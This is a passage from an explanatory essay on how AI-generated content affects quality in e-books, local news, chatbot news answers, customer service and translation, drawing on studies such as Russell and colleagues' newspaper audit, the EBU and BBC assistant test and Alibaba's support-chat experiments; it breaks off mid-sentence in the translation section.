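Amazon doesn't tell readers which e-books contain AI text. Average quality fell, as the model predicts, because more weak books were added. Good authors didn't leave. Readers seem able to avoid much of the bad work. AI titles get fewer ratings and lower scores, and their share of revenue is smaller than their share of books on sale. Readers can try a preview, look at the star rating, or stick with a familiar author. These don't reveal whether AI wrote a book, but they give some idea of whether it is good, which most readers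 care about more.

Prices also don't fit a lemons market, where good and bad work sell at the same price. AI books in the detector sample cost $7.93 on average, compared with $16.53 for human-written ones. Some of that difference reflects subject matter, because expensive medical and law books are less likely to be AI-written than travel guides.

In genre fiction, hidden AI work could still be causing the damage that Akerlof described. None of the 14,419 books carried a disclosure about whether it contained AI text, and the AI-written ones took a growing share of sales. Those books may have gotten better, or readers may have been unable to tell what they were buying and would otherwise have chosen differently. Professional publishers also have trouble identifying AI text. In 2026 Hachette cancelled a horror novel, *Shy Girl*, after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated.

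Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that AI books sell better when readers aren't told about the AI, but they have no data to test this. Amazon may have some, because it requires authors to declare AI-generated text when they upload a book, though it doesn't show those declarations to readers.

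## Is AI-written news worse, and do readers notice?

The best evidence comes from American newspapers in 2025, where AI-written articles contained invented claims about eight times as often as human-written ones. Readers had little chance of noticing, because newspapers rarely disclosed AI use and most errors were hard to spot. Some newsrooms where people check every AI draft report no such problem, but the evidence comes mainly from their own editors.

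Readers can tell when a novel is dull, but an article that misquotes a county commissioner reads as smoothly as an accurate one, and few people who missed the meeting would notice the error. Accuracy in news is therefore largely a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using it. A newspaper that checks its facts less may lose hardly any subscribers until someone catches a bad mistake.

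Checking also costs more per reader at a small newspaper, just as it does for a book that sells few copies, and local newspapers tend to have less money.

### How much of the news AI writes

Between June and September 2025, Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles from the websites of 1,528 American newspapers. The detector Pangram labelled 5.2% of them AI-generated and 3.9% a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 9.1% overall, 9.3% at newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, and 1.7% at larger ones.

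That comparison counts articles, so a few small newspapers that publish a lot of AI text weigh heavily in it. When Russell and colleagues averaged over newspapers, the gap shrank to 8.5% for small newspapers against 5.0% for large ones, and the medians were only 2.9% and 1.8%. Most small newspapers used little AI. Circulation figures existed for only about half the newspapers, and just 24 of those were large.

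Ownership seems to matter at least as much as size. AI text appeared in more than 15% of articles at newspapers owned by Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, and in under 1% at those owned by Hearst. AI use was highest in weather reports, which follow a template, but it was also common in health articles, where a mistake can do more harm. In articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish, AI use reached 31%.

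Newspapers rarely told readers when they used AI. In the July 2026 conference version of their study, Russell and colleagues found disclosures in five of 100 flagged articles. Of 200 newspapers they looked up, 186 had no public policy on AI. Editors have a reason not to disclose AI use, since an AI label can lower readers' trust.

These percentages may change. The researchers have added articles up to June 2026 and rescored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, according to their log, AI News Audit's *Updates* (2025).

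### Counting invented claims

The figure of eight times comes from 200 articles that the researchers checked by hand, 100 that Pangram labelled AI-written and 100 that it labelled human-written. They compared statistics with published data and quotations with transcripts. One AI-labelled article put the share of American women on Medicaid at 52%, when the true figure is 19%. Another gave 2030 as the end date of a government program that expires in 2027. Most of the quotations in a report on a county board meeting did not match the transcript. A newspaper's article about its own history said the paper prints five days a week, when it prints twice a week.

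With only 100 articles in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to about 20, so the direction of the difference is far more certain than its size. The check also left out articles that mixed human and AI writing, which made up over 40% of the articles with any AI text.

If the 200 articles are typical, about 2% of the articles in the collection were AI-generated and contained an invented claim, while about 4.5% were human-written and contained one. Readers in 2025 were still more likely to meet an invented claim in a human-written article, because there were so many more human-written articles.

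Pangram, which employs some of the researchers, launched a news-monitoring service to coincide with the study, so the company benefits if AI news looks common and alarming. Results from a rival detector, GPTZero, provide some independent support. On a test set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 98% of Pangram's human labels but only 78% of its AI labels. If GPTZero was right every time they disagreed, AI use would be somewhat lower than 9.1%. Labelling errors are less likely to explain the gap in invented claims, because they would usually make the two groups look more alike. But if the people checking the claims knew which articles Pangram had flagged, they may have checked those more thoroughly.

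Weak newsrooms are a more serious problem for the comparison, because a newspaper that has laid off its copy editors may make more mistakes and also turn to AI. Part of the gap might therefore exist without AI. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared e-books by the same author, well over half of the gap between AI and human titles disappeared. The equivalent test for news would compare AI and human articles from the same newspaper. Weak newsrooms probably don't explain the whole gap, though. To do so, they would have to put invented claims into about 41% of their human-written articles, and the rate for human-written articles in general is 5%.

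### Drafts that people check

The Cleveland newspaper *The Plain Dealer* and its website, Cleveland.com, use AI in a way that should avoid most of these errors. According to *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), reporters gather the facts and give their notes to an "AI rewrite specialist," who uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn them into an article. The specialist and the reporter then both check the article, especially the quotations, which the AI is most likely to get wrong.

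Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that errors come up but that none had reached publication. She said that reporters write as many stories a week as before and have gained an extra day for reporting. One of them used the time to visit families at home in a rural county and talk to them about a proposed land deal.

If this is accurate, readers lose a little in the writing but gain in the reporting. The reporter, Hannah Drown, said the drafts aren't exactly what she would have written. But Atassi runs the experiment, and a newsroom can count only the errors it catches. An outside check like Russell and colleagues' would be much better evidence.

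Readers can identify only some of these articles. Those with the shared byline "Advance Local Express Desk" carry a note that AI tools helped produce them (Oremus and Nover, 2026, *The Washington Post*). According to CJR, that byline appears only when the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. Otherwise, only the reporter's name appears. The editor, Chris Quinn, compares AI to Microsoft Excel, which nobody expects a newspaper to disclose.

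### A reading list that nobody checked

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer supplement called "Heat Index", with a list of 15 recommended books. According to Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025), the first 10 were not real. Fortune (2025) reported that the author, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research without checking its output, and that the supplement's distributor, King Features, fired him. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had also printed the supplement.

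Looking up 15 titles takes perhaps a quarter of an hour, or $10 of an editor's time at $40 an hour, but nobody had the job of doing it. The *Sun-Times* bought the section from King Features. According to 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, an executive at the newspaper's owner said no one there had reviewed this insert or earlier ones like it. The cover carried the newspaper's name and nothing to show that the content came from outside, so readers reasonably took it for the newspaper's work.

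King Features belongs to Hearst, whose own newspapers were among the lightest users of AI in the data Russell and colleagues collected that summer. A publisher can keep AI out of its newsroom and still sell or print AI text produced elsewhere.

The list caused a scandal partly because anyone could catch the mistake by trying to buy one of the books, whereas an invented quotation from a zoning meeting might never have been noticed.

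Other newsrooms fall between these two. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that *Business Insider* removed two freelance essays that appeared to be AI-written. A few months later, the site began publishing its own AI stories on subjects such as lottery jackpots, under an AI byline and with human editors in charge. *The Washington Post* kept its AI-generated podcasts after its journalists complained of errors in them. *The New York Times* uses AI to search large collections of documents but doesn't let it write articles.

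### A human story or no story?

Whether an AI article leaves readers worse off depends on what they would have read otherwise. Suppose an accurate article is worth 10 points to its readers and one with an invented claim is worth nothing. With invented claims in 41% of AI articles and 5% of human ones, an AI article is worth 5.9 points on average and a human one 9.5. Readers lose 3.6 points when AI replaces a reporter, but gain 5.9 when it covers something no reporter would have covered.

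If an invented claim does 30 units of damage, the AI article is worth −2.3, and readers would be better off with no article. A wrong attendance figure for an ice-carving festival probably does less damage than that. A wrong expiry date for a government program could do that much, because someone who believes it may apply too late.

Editors tend to say that without AI the stories would not have been written at all. According to Slashdot's *Ohio Newspaper Removes Writing From Reporters' Jobs* (2026), Cleveland.com adopted its system to extend coverage into counties it could no longer staff with full teams. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported that when the newspaper later published AI-made videos without disclosure, Quinn told another journalist that the newspaper lacked the resources to make them any other way.

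That may be true in Cleveland, but it isn't true everywhere. Russell and colleagues also followed ten reporters who had published before ChatGPT and had several recent articles flagged. Nine of them had at least ten years' experience. The share of their articles with AI text rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, and none of the ten disclosed it. They had been writing their own stories, so much of the AI text probably replaced human writing. But they are some of the heaviest users, and the figures don't show whether they also published more.

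Staff cuts make the question harder to answer. *Business Insider* laid off a fifth of its staff some months before its AI stories began. The reading list came out two months after a fifth of the *Sun-Times* staff took buyouts, according to NPR (2025), though the newspaper already bought such supplements from outside. It is fair to compare an AI article with no article if the money had already run out, but if a publisher cuts reporters because it expects AI to fill the space, the fair comparison is with the article those reporters would have written.

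### People who accept the errors

Newspaper readers mostly can't choose between human and AI articles, because they can't tell which is which. People who ask a chatbot about the news know they are using AI, so their choices are better evidence of how much accuracy they will give up for convenience.

CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026) describes two interview studies. In one, from Northwestern University, all 20 participants preferred asking AI to going to a news publisher, even though they knew the answers were imperfect. They liked getting a short answer without advertisements or paywalls, but still turned to established news outlets when the stakes were high. In the other study, 53 people gave similar reasons for using AI and also liked being able to ask follow-up questions.

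For these people, a less accurate product is the better choice. The samples are far too small to show how common such people are, and the trade-off makes sense only if they know roughly how often the answers are wrong.

### How often chatbots get the news wrong

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The assistants had answered 30 questions that audiences had asked, in 14 languages, in late May and early June 2025.

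The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20% of all answers, and problems with sourcing, such as a link that didn't support the claim, affected 31%. Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the others.

Answers to harder questions also had more problems. Leaving sourcing aside, graders found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The second question involves judgment, so reasonable journalists might grade the same answer differently.

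The test may have made the assistants look somewhat worse than they are in ordinary use. Each question included an instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which most people wouldn't add. The graders also worked for organisations that compete with AI companies for audiences and want regulators to act.

Assistants had improved since the BBC's first round of testing, published in February 2025. The share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own sample fell from 51% in that round to 37% in this one. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly.

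Other researchers have since tested newer systems on narrower tasks. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026) tested six chatbots in February on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting. Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (*NewsBench*, 2026) tested four leading models in May on 3,135 questions about politics and current events. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of news articles written by AI tools in web browsers.

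| Test | What the AI had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suzgun and colleagues | Choose the right answer out of five | 69% to 96% correct, depending on the chatbot |
| Wilde and colleagues | Write an answer, with web search available | 9% to 43% of answers contained a false claim |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarise an article | 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article, and 15% went beyond it |

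AI seems to make the fewest mistakes when it is given the article, which is how the Cleveland newsroom uses it. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, over 70% of errors came from finding the wrong source or none. Chatbots' scores fell from 88% to 96% on ordinary questions to between 19% and 70% when a question contained a subtle false assumption, as a half-remembered headline might. They also did worse when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

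The 43% in the middle row sounds worse than it is because the answers were long. The models made 11 to 19 checkable claims per answer, and 0.9% to 4.3% of those claims were false. Experts often disagreed about which claims were false, and the AI grader tended to reject claims that the experts had accepted.

Cheaper models weren't always worse. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, came last in the February test with 69%. But Gemini 3 Flash, Google's lighter model, scored 95.6%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's 93.7%. Flash had also written the questions, which may have helped it a little.

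People who give up a chatbot may turn to a search engine instead of a newspaper, which isn't always an improvement. In a test by NPR and NewsGuard, chatbots were less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*). The AI summaries above search results did less well.

### What users notice

Users catch some of the mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of American adults who get news from chatbots said they had come across information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true. Many others probably don't look for mistakes. In a BBC survey cited in the EBU and BBC report, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

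Outdated answers are especially hard to notice because someone who asks only once has nothing to compare the answer with. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that many answers were reliable, but that chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, or gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

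Many users judge an AI answer by whether it cites familiar news outlets. Participants in the Northwestern study scanned the citations for names such as CNN, often without opening the links, and some said they could trust the answer because they trusted CNN. But sourcing was the most common kind of significant problem in the EBU and BBC test, so a familiar name in the citations is a poor reason to trust an answer.

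In the BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. AI companies therefore have less reason to fix such errors than they would if users blamed only them.

Chatbots may also be reducing the income that pays for reporting. The EBU and BBC report cites the *Financial Times*, which said that search traffic had fallen by 25% to 30%. Chatbots' answers also depend on that reporting. The researcher Marianne Aubin Le Quéré found that when people asked for information, such as crime figures, about places with little local news, Google's AI summaries were shorter and less specific, and relied heavily on large databases.

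## What happens to customer service when AI answers?

Unlike people who ask a chatbot about the news, customers with a billing problem don't choose whether AI answers them. How well they are served depends heavily on whether AI helps a support worker or replaces one. Most of the favourable evidence comes from companies where a person still answered and AI only suggested replies. In the best experiment where AI did the answering, chats got shorter but customers rated them much lower.

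### AI that helps the person answering

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support workers at a large business-software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant, built on an early GPT model, read each chat and suggested replies, which workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers followed about 38% of the suggestions.

With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour. Chats, which had averaged 43 minutes, became 3.7 minutes shorter. The share of problems resolved stayed at about 82%, and customer satisfaction barely changed. Managers decided who got the tool first, which could have biased the estimate. But a pilot with about 50 workers, which gave the assistant to roughly half of them at random, produced similar gains.

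The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. The assistant had learned from the best workers' chats, so its suggestions added little to what they already knew. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it distracted them, or tempted them to send its ready-made replies instead of writing better ones. The assistant also keeps learning from these workers' chats, so its own quality could suffer later.

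*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Over eight weeks, 5,940 support workers with less than a year's experience handled 2.56 million chats about refunds, returns and deliveries. For the last four weeks, in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave 2,895 randomly chosen workers an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution.

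Workers given the assistant identified the customer's problem about 8% faster, but their chats were only 1% shorter overall. Average ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. These figures include workers who ignored the tool, and workers used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days didn't change. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba didn't change its rules on what workers could offer, so the assistant could improve the conversation but couldn't add solutions.

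The effect varied widely among workers. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the worst-rated fifth by an estimated 0.81 points and lowered those of the best-rated fifth by 0.28. The rate of repeat contacts among the best workers' customers also rose by 0.9 percentage points. Support workers at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones seem to have used the time they saved to switch between chats more. When they used the assistant, they spent over a quarter more time in other customers' chats before returning to a customer, though that estimate is only borderline significant. They also replied more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

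Part of this spread may be luck. Ni and colleagues sorted workers by their ratings in the four weeks before the test, when each had received only about 33 on average. A few angry customers were therefore enough to put some workers in the bottom fifth, and these workers' ratings would have recovered anyway. A comparison with bottom-fifth workers who had no assistant should remove this effect. But the ratings of bottom-fifth workers with the assistant rose by 0.80 points in total, almost exactly the gain credited to the assistant, which would mean that those without it hardly recovered. The estimates for the best and worst workers are therefore probably too large. The decline among the best workers is still believable, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a small one and checked for the same statistical problem.

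### AI that answers, with a person watching

Six months later, Alibaba let AI conduct some chats itself. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 support workers and their 680,676 chats through August 2024. From the middle of the month, 302 of these workers, chosen at random, supervised an AI system that handled standard problems, which made up only 5.8% of chats, while they answered everything else themselves. The workers could take over at any time, and monitoring software requested help when the AI couldn't solve a problem or the customer became frustrated.

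| Change compared with workers who had no AI system | Standard problems, open to AI | All other chats | Every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat length | −15% | −2% | −3% |
| Customer rating (out of 5) | −0.41 | +0.09 | No significant change |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

(Wang and colleagues report the 15% fall as 16.8% because, like Goldberg and Lam in their stock-image study, they read logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.)

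Handing standard problems to AI left workers more time for other customers, who gave higher ratings as a result. This offset the lower ratings on AI chats mainly because AI handled so few chats. If half of all chats were open to AI and both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would fall by about 0.16 points.

The finding on repeat contacts is also weaker than it looks. Among standard problems, repeat contacts rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. The rise was statistically significant when Wang and colleagues analysed the same data by the hour instead of by the day.

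To find out where the ratings fell, they compared 11,069 chats that the AI system started with similar chats that people handled throughout.

| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −48% | −0.86 | No significant change |
| Software flagged a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | +21% | No significant change | No significant change |
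| The worker chose to step in | 12% | +10% | −0.52 | −3 points (borderline) |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +50% | −0.93 | +6 points |

The figures in the last row are the worst partly because Wang and colleagues included only customers who had already become annoyed, while the comparison chats include many that went smoothly. Some of the annoyed customers would have been annoyed with a person too.

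The first row is stronger evidence against AI. It covers only the chats that AI finished without any trouble that the software or the supervisor noticed, which should make AI look better. These chats took about half as long, yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower, and they account for roughly two thirds of the total drop in ratings. Repeat contacts didn't rise, so Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the AI communicated. It's also possible that some customers still had a problem and didn't bother to return.

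Workers who took over from the AI did well when they joined early, before the customer was upset. When the software called them in after the customer was already frustrated, they sent fewer messages and tried less hard to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these chats were beyond saving. Pay may also have contributed. Alibaba multiplied a worker's pay by a quality bonus for chats that only people could handle, but paid by the number of chats for standard problems. Workers who saved their effort for the chats with a bonus would produce the same pattern, including the better ratings on those chats.

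Customers rated only about one chat in six, and the experiment ran for just 17 days, using a system from 2024. Alibaba also let every customer reach a person, so the results can't show what happens when a company removes that option.

### When giving up counts as success

A manager at Alibaba who looked only at speed and repeat contacts would have thought the AI system was a clear success. Many companies rely on an even more misleading measure, the containment rate. Ada, a company that sells customer-service AI, defines it as the percentage of users who talk to a chatbot and leave without speaking to a person. Some of these users leave because they are tired of trying, but the idea behind the rate is that they all got what they needed. Angselius Schönbeck, in *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, writes that the rate measures whether customers "gave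 up trying to reach a human."

In this invented example, 1,000 customers contact a phone company's chatbot, which solves 600 of their problems. At first, customers can easily ask for a person. Then the company hides that option several menus deep. Human agents solve nine in ten of the problems that reach them and cost $5 per customer, compared with 10 cents for the chatbot.

| Invented example, per 1,000 customers | Person easy to reach | Person hard to reach |
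|---|---|---|
| Chatbot solves the problem | 600 | 600 |
| Customer gives up | 100 | 320 |
| Customer reaches a person | 300 | 80 |
| Containment rate | 70% | 92% |
| Problems solved in total | 870 | 672 |
| Cost to the company | $1,600 | $500 |

The chatbot is no better than before, but containment has risen by 22 points and costs have fallen by more than two thirds, while 198 more customers have an unsolved problem. The cost per solved problem has also dropped, from $1.84 to $0.74, so even a manager who had stopped trusting containment could approve the change.

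The company saves $1,100, or about $5.56 for each extra problem left unsolved. A customer charged twice for a month's service loses far more than that. The company still saves money as long as cancellations and refunds cost it an average of less than $5.56 per extra unsolved problem.

Customers who try again can make the figures look even better. If 100 of those who gave up return the next day and give up again, the company's containment rate rises to almost 93%, or 1,020 of 1,100 contacts. The company could identify these customers by linking their two calls. To find the ones who never call back, it would have to contact a sample of "contained" customers a week later and ask whether the problem was fixed.

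Even a repeat-contact rate is hard to interpret without knowing the rate for human staff. In the August 2024 experiment at Alibaba, where people handled nearly all the chats, customers came back about the same problem within seven days after 43% of chats. An AI system with a 40% repeat rate might therefore be doing as well as the staff there, but it would be doing much worse than staff at a company where they normally solve problems at the first attempt.

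### Complaints are harder than questions

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models on 2,500 simulated complaints, based on public messages that customers had sent to companies on X. The complaints covered 184 categories, such as problems with flights, hotels and deliveries. An AI model played the customer and revealed details gradually, depending on what the service model said. The conversation ended when the customer accepted a solution or left. A second AI then rated how the service model had treated the customer, how it had handled the process, and whether the outcome was fair, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

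Averaged over the five industries in the test, customers walked away from GPT-5 in about 4% of complaints and from GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI marketed for its low cost, in about 43%. None of the seven models tested is among the strongest of late 2026, but companies often run older and cheaper ones. Every model would have had a containment rate of 100%, because the simulation offered no way to reach a person.

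Many models offered compensation before gathering the details of the complaint. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, made its first offer in its opening reply 92% of the time, when it had less than a fifth of the details the customer could give. Models scored better when they had all the details from the start, so part of the problem was that they didn't ask for them. They often failed to take the lead with passive customers and gave in too easily to aggressive ones. If real systems behave the same way, aggressive customers will get better results than passive ones.

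Unlike in the containment example, the company has a reason to fix this failure, because it pays for the unnecessary compensation itself. The simulation also suggests that the fix need not be expensive. Written procedures raised GPT-5's average score from 3.45 to 3.92 and cut the share of customers who walked away from DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 11% to 2%. When Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on good examples of complaint handling, the share of customers who walked away fell from 21% to 4%. The model also offered about half as much compensation and scored slightly higher than GPT-5. But the training targeted the weaknesses that the test had revealed, and the customers were simulated.

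Ng and colleagues didn't test human workers on the same complaints, so their results can't show whether AI handles complaints worse than people do. People might also offer compensation too early or give in to shouting, especially when a manager is timing them. The models had no access to a company's billing system or full policies, so they may have done worse than a system with that access would. But a simulated customer may be easier to satisfy than a real one whose holiday the airline has ruined.

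AI can also replace something customers already disliked, such as an automated phone menu. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that the British bank NatWest built to sort reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments and send customers to the right team. On about 3,000 simulated cases based on past phone calls, the best version classified them about 31% more accurately than the bank's older phone menu. The gain was 16% when the bank's own experts played the customers.

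That is probably a real improvement, since a customer who has lost money to a scammer would rather explain what happened than choose from a phone menu. The chatbot also hands vulnerable customers to specialist staff. But Atreya and colleagues compared the chatbot with a phone menu, not a person, and they report no outcomes for real customers. They also used an AI judge, which agreed with the human experts only about 60% of the time on whether the chatbot showed empathy or would frustrate a customer. On a yes-or-no question, guessing would give about 50% agreement if both answers were equally common.

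### Few independent figures

There is little independent data on how satisfied customers are with AI service. Companies hold the ratings and choose what to publish, and both Alibaba papers have Alibaba employees among their authors. Outside auditors review public agencies, but they have mostly found that the agencies don't measure whether their AI service succeeds.

TIGTA (2026), the inspector general for the US tax agency, the IRS, found that the IRS had expanded its collections department's chat service without any performance measures and that the data it did collect were unreliable. A taxpayer who gets wrong information from a chat could file an inaccurate tax return.

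According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, IRS staff, not chatbots, held 635,684 live chats with taxpayers in 2023 and 2024, and the agency classified 290,181 of them, or 46%, as resolved. Auditors warned that poor data made the true rate uncertain. The IRS hasn't surveyed taxpayers after live chats since September 2022. It does survey chatbot users, but the survey has two questions and no room for comments.

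The Taxpayer Advocate Service, which represents taxpayers within the IRS, wants the agency to measure whether it resolved the taxpayer's problem, not just whether the taxpayer reached an employee, a voicebot or a chatbot. Phone statistics can also make service look better than it is. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) describes an audit that found callers to the US Social Security Administration waited longer than its published figures suggested.

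### Call-centre jobs

Call-centre employment has begun to fall, as it would if companies were replacing support workers on a large scale. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such fall in any earlier quarter since 2009, and the latest fall was the steepest. The decline started in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing.

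The timing is consistent with AI being the cause but doesn't prove it. Headcount may be falling because customers call less now that apps and websites do more, or because companies have simply stopped answering. The industry expects AI to reduce costs. TP, one of the largest call-centre operators, is aiming to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and the head of its competitor TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%.

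Rogelberg (2026), however, reported in August that overseas call-centre employment was still growing rapidly, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Both accounts can be right if a few countries are gaining work while the world total shrinks. A company that wants cheaper service can hire workers abroad instead of using a chatbot, and those workers can still ask a customer what went wrong.

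After the 5.3% drop, almost 95% of the jobs at the peak still exist, so most companies have not handed customer service over to AI. Some that did so early, including Klarna and Commonwealth Bank, have partly reversed that decision. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of call-centre workers in middle-income countries who change occupation move to better-paid work in technical support, customer success, or software and data. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

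## What happens to translation when machines do the first draft or all of it?

Translators earn less per word, some leave the profession, and readers get a great deal of translation that nobody would have paid a person to do. It is harder to tell whether the paid work has got worse, because the buyer often can't read it. Suppose a Belgian manufacturer that can't read Polish orders a Polish version of its safety manual. Its Polish customers haven't seen the original, so a fluent sentence that has lost the word "not" looks fine to both the manufacturer and the customers.

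That makes translation close to a pure credence good. Paying a second translator to check the work adds about 30% to the cost at typical Belgian agency rates, and the buyer can't judge the second translator either. A publisher with Polish-speaking editors is better able to judge a translation, as is a viewer who partly understands a subtitled film's original dialogue.

### From machine draft to finished text

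Many agencies now start with a machine translation. Quality-estimation software may then predict how good each sentence is without a human translation for comparison. According to *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), the industry widely uses such software to sort machine output, for example to decide which sentences a person should see.

Correcting a machine translation by hand is called post-editing. In light post-editing, the translator fixes only what would mislead or confuse a reader. In full post-editing, the text should end up as good as a human translation. Sometimes a second person revises it.

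Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, surveyed 176 freelancers in Belgium in 2024. Agencies paid them an average of €0.10 a word for translation, €0.06 for post-editing and €0.03 for revision. The survey didn't separate light from full post-editing. At those rates, translators would earn the following for a 1,000-word text:

| Workflow | Translators' pay |
|---|---|
| One person translates, another revises | €130 |
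| One person translates | €100 |
| One person post-edits everything | €60 |
| One person post-edits the 60% of the text that software marks as doubtful (invented share) | €36 |
| Nobody checks the machine's output | €0 |

Actual pay is often lower because agencies usually discount passages that resemble earlier translations. They did so in 72% of the translation arrangements in the survey and 81% of the post-editing ones.

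To earn as much per hour from post-editing as from translating, a freelancer has to work about 1.7 times as fast. If post-editing 1,000 words pays €60, and checking them carefully takes two hours while skimming them takes one, the careful editor earns €30 an hour and the careless one earns €60. Neither the agency nor the client can easily tell their work apart. This is the problem in Fahn and colleagues' model of careless work, and the lower rate for post-editing makes it worse.

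Hourly pay would let post-editors take more care without earning less for their time, though it would also reward slowness. Of the 81 Belgian freelancers who gave a preference, 59 wanted hourly pay for post-editing, but agencies usually paid by the word. Swiss freelancers who post-edit directly for clients mostly charge by the hour, and they charge about the same as for revising a human translation, so post-editing doesn't have to be poorly paid.

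Clients may not know which service they are buying. In their *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), Girletti and Lefer also asked how often freelancers sold post-editing as ordinary translation, at the full rate and without telling the client. Sixty percent said never, 15% rarely, 12% sometimes, 10% often and 2% always. Some who answered "never" added that they consulted machine translations but didn't count that as post-editing. A client loses little if the translator rewrites the draft thoroughly, but can't tell whether that happened.

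### How good are the drafts?

*AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)* (Briva-Iglesias and Dogru, 2025) compares five systems for translating a 537-word contract and a 116-word news text from English into Spanish, Catalan and Turkish. The systems were Google Translate, the chatbot model GPT-4o, the reasoning model o1-preview, and two set-ups in which copies of GPT-4o were assigned the roles of translator, reviewer and editor. In one set-up the copies worked in sequence, and in the other they could do up to three rounds of revision.

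Professional translators with over ten years' experience rated fluency and accuracy from 1 to 4. The paper doesn't say how many raters there were. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest in five of the six comparisons and averaged 3.91 for accuracy, compared with 3.67 for Google Translate. The set-up with repeated revision had the most fluent Spanish but the lowest scores of all in Turkish, where it used wrong and inconsistent terms.

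Automatic scores, which measure how closely a translation resembles a human one, gave a different ranking, with Google Translate first in seven of 12 comparisons. A firm that used those scores to choose a system would not have picked the one the professionals preferred.

The price differences between machine systems are small next to the cost of human post-editing. For each language, Google Translate cost about 4 cents, GPT-4o 1.4 cents, and the set-up with repeated revision between 19 and 23 cents. Briva-Iglesias and Dogru call the added cost steep, which it is for a website translating millions of pages. But a Belgian agency would pay a person about €39 to post-edit the same 653 words. If a better draft saved that person even one minute, it would be worth the extra 20 cents. Briva-Iglesias and Dogru couldn't measure the cost of o1-preview, but at its listed price it would have cost less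 than a dollar even if it had produced ten times as much text as GPT-4o.

Two short texts are little evidence for any ranking, and all five systems are now well behind the best. The test included no human translation, so it can't show how far the machines fell short of one. An average of 3.9 out of 4 also doesn't rule out a serious mistake in one clause of a contract.

### What does a person add?

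Post-editing greatly improves specialised texts, but the result depends on who does it. Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, used DeepL, Systran and the European Commission's eTranslation to translate scientific abstracts about language technology from English into French. Sixteen experts in that field and four people with a language background (a mix of translators, linguists, students and teachers) post-edited some of the translations.

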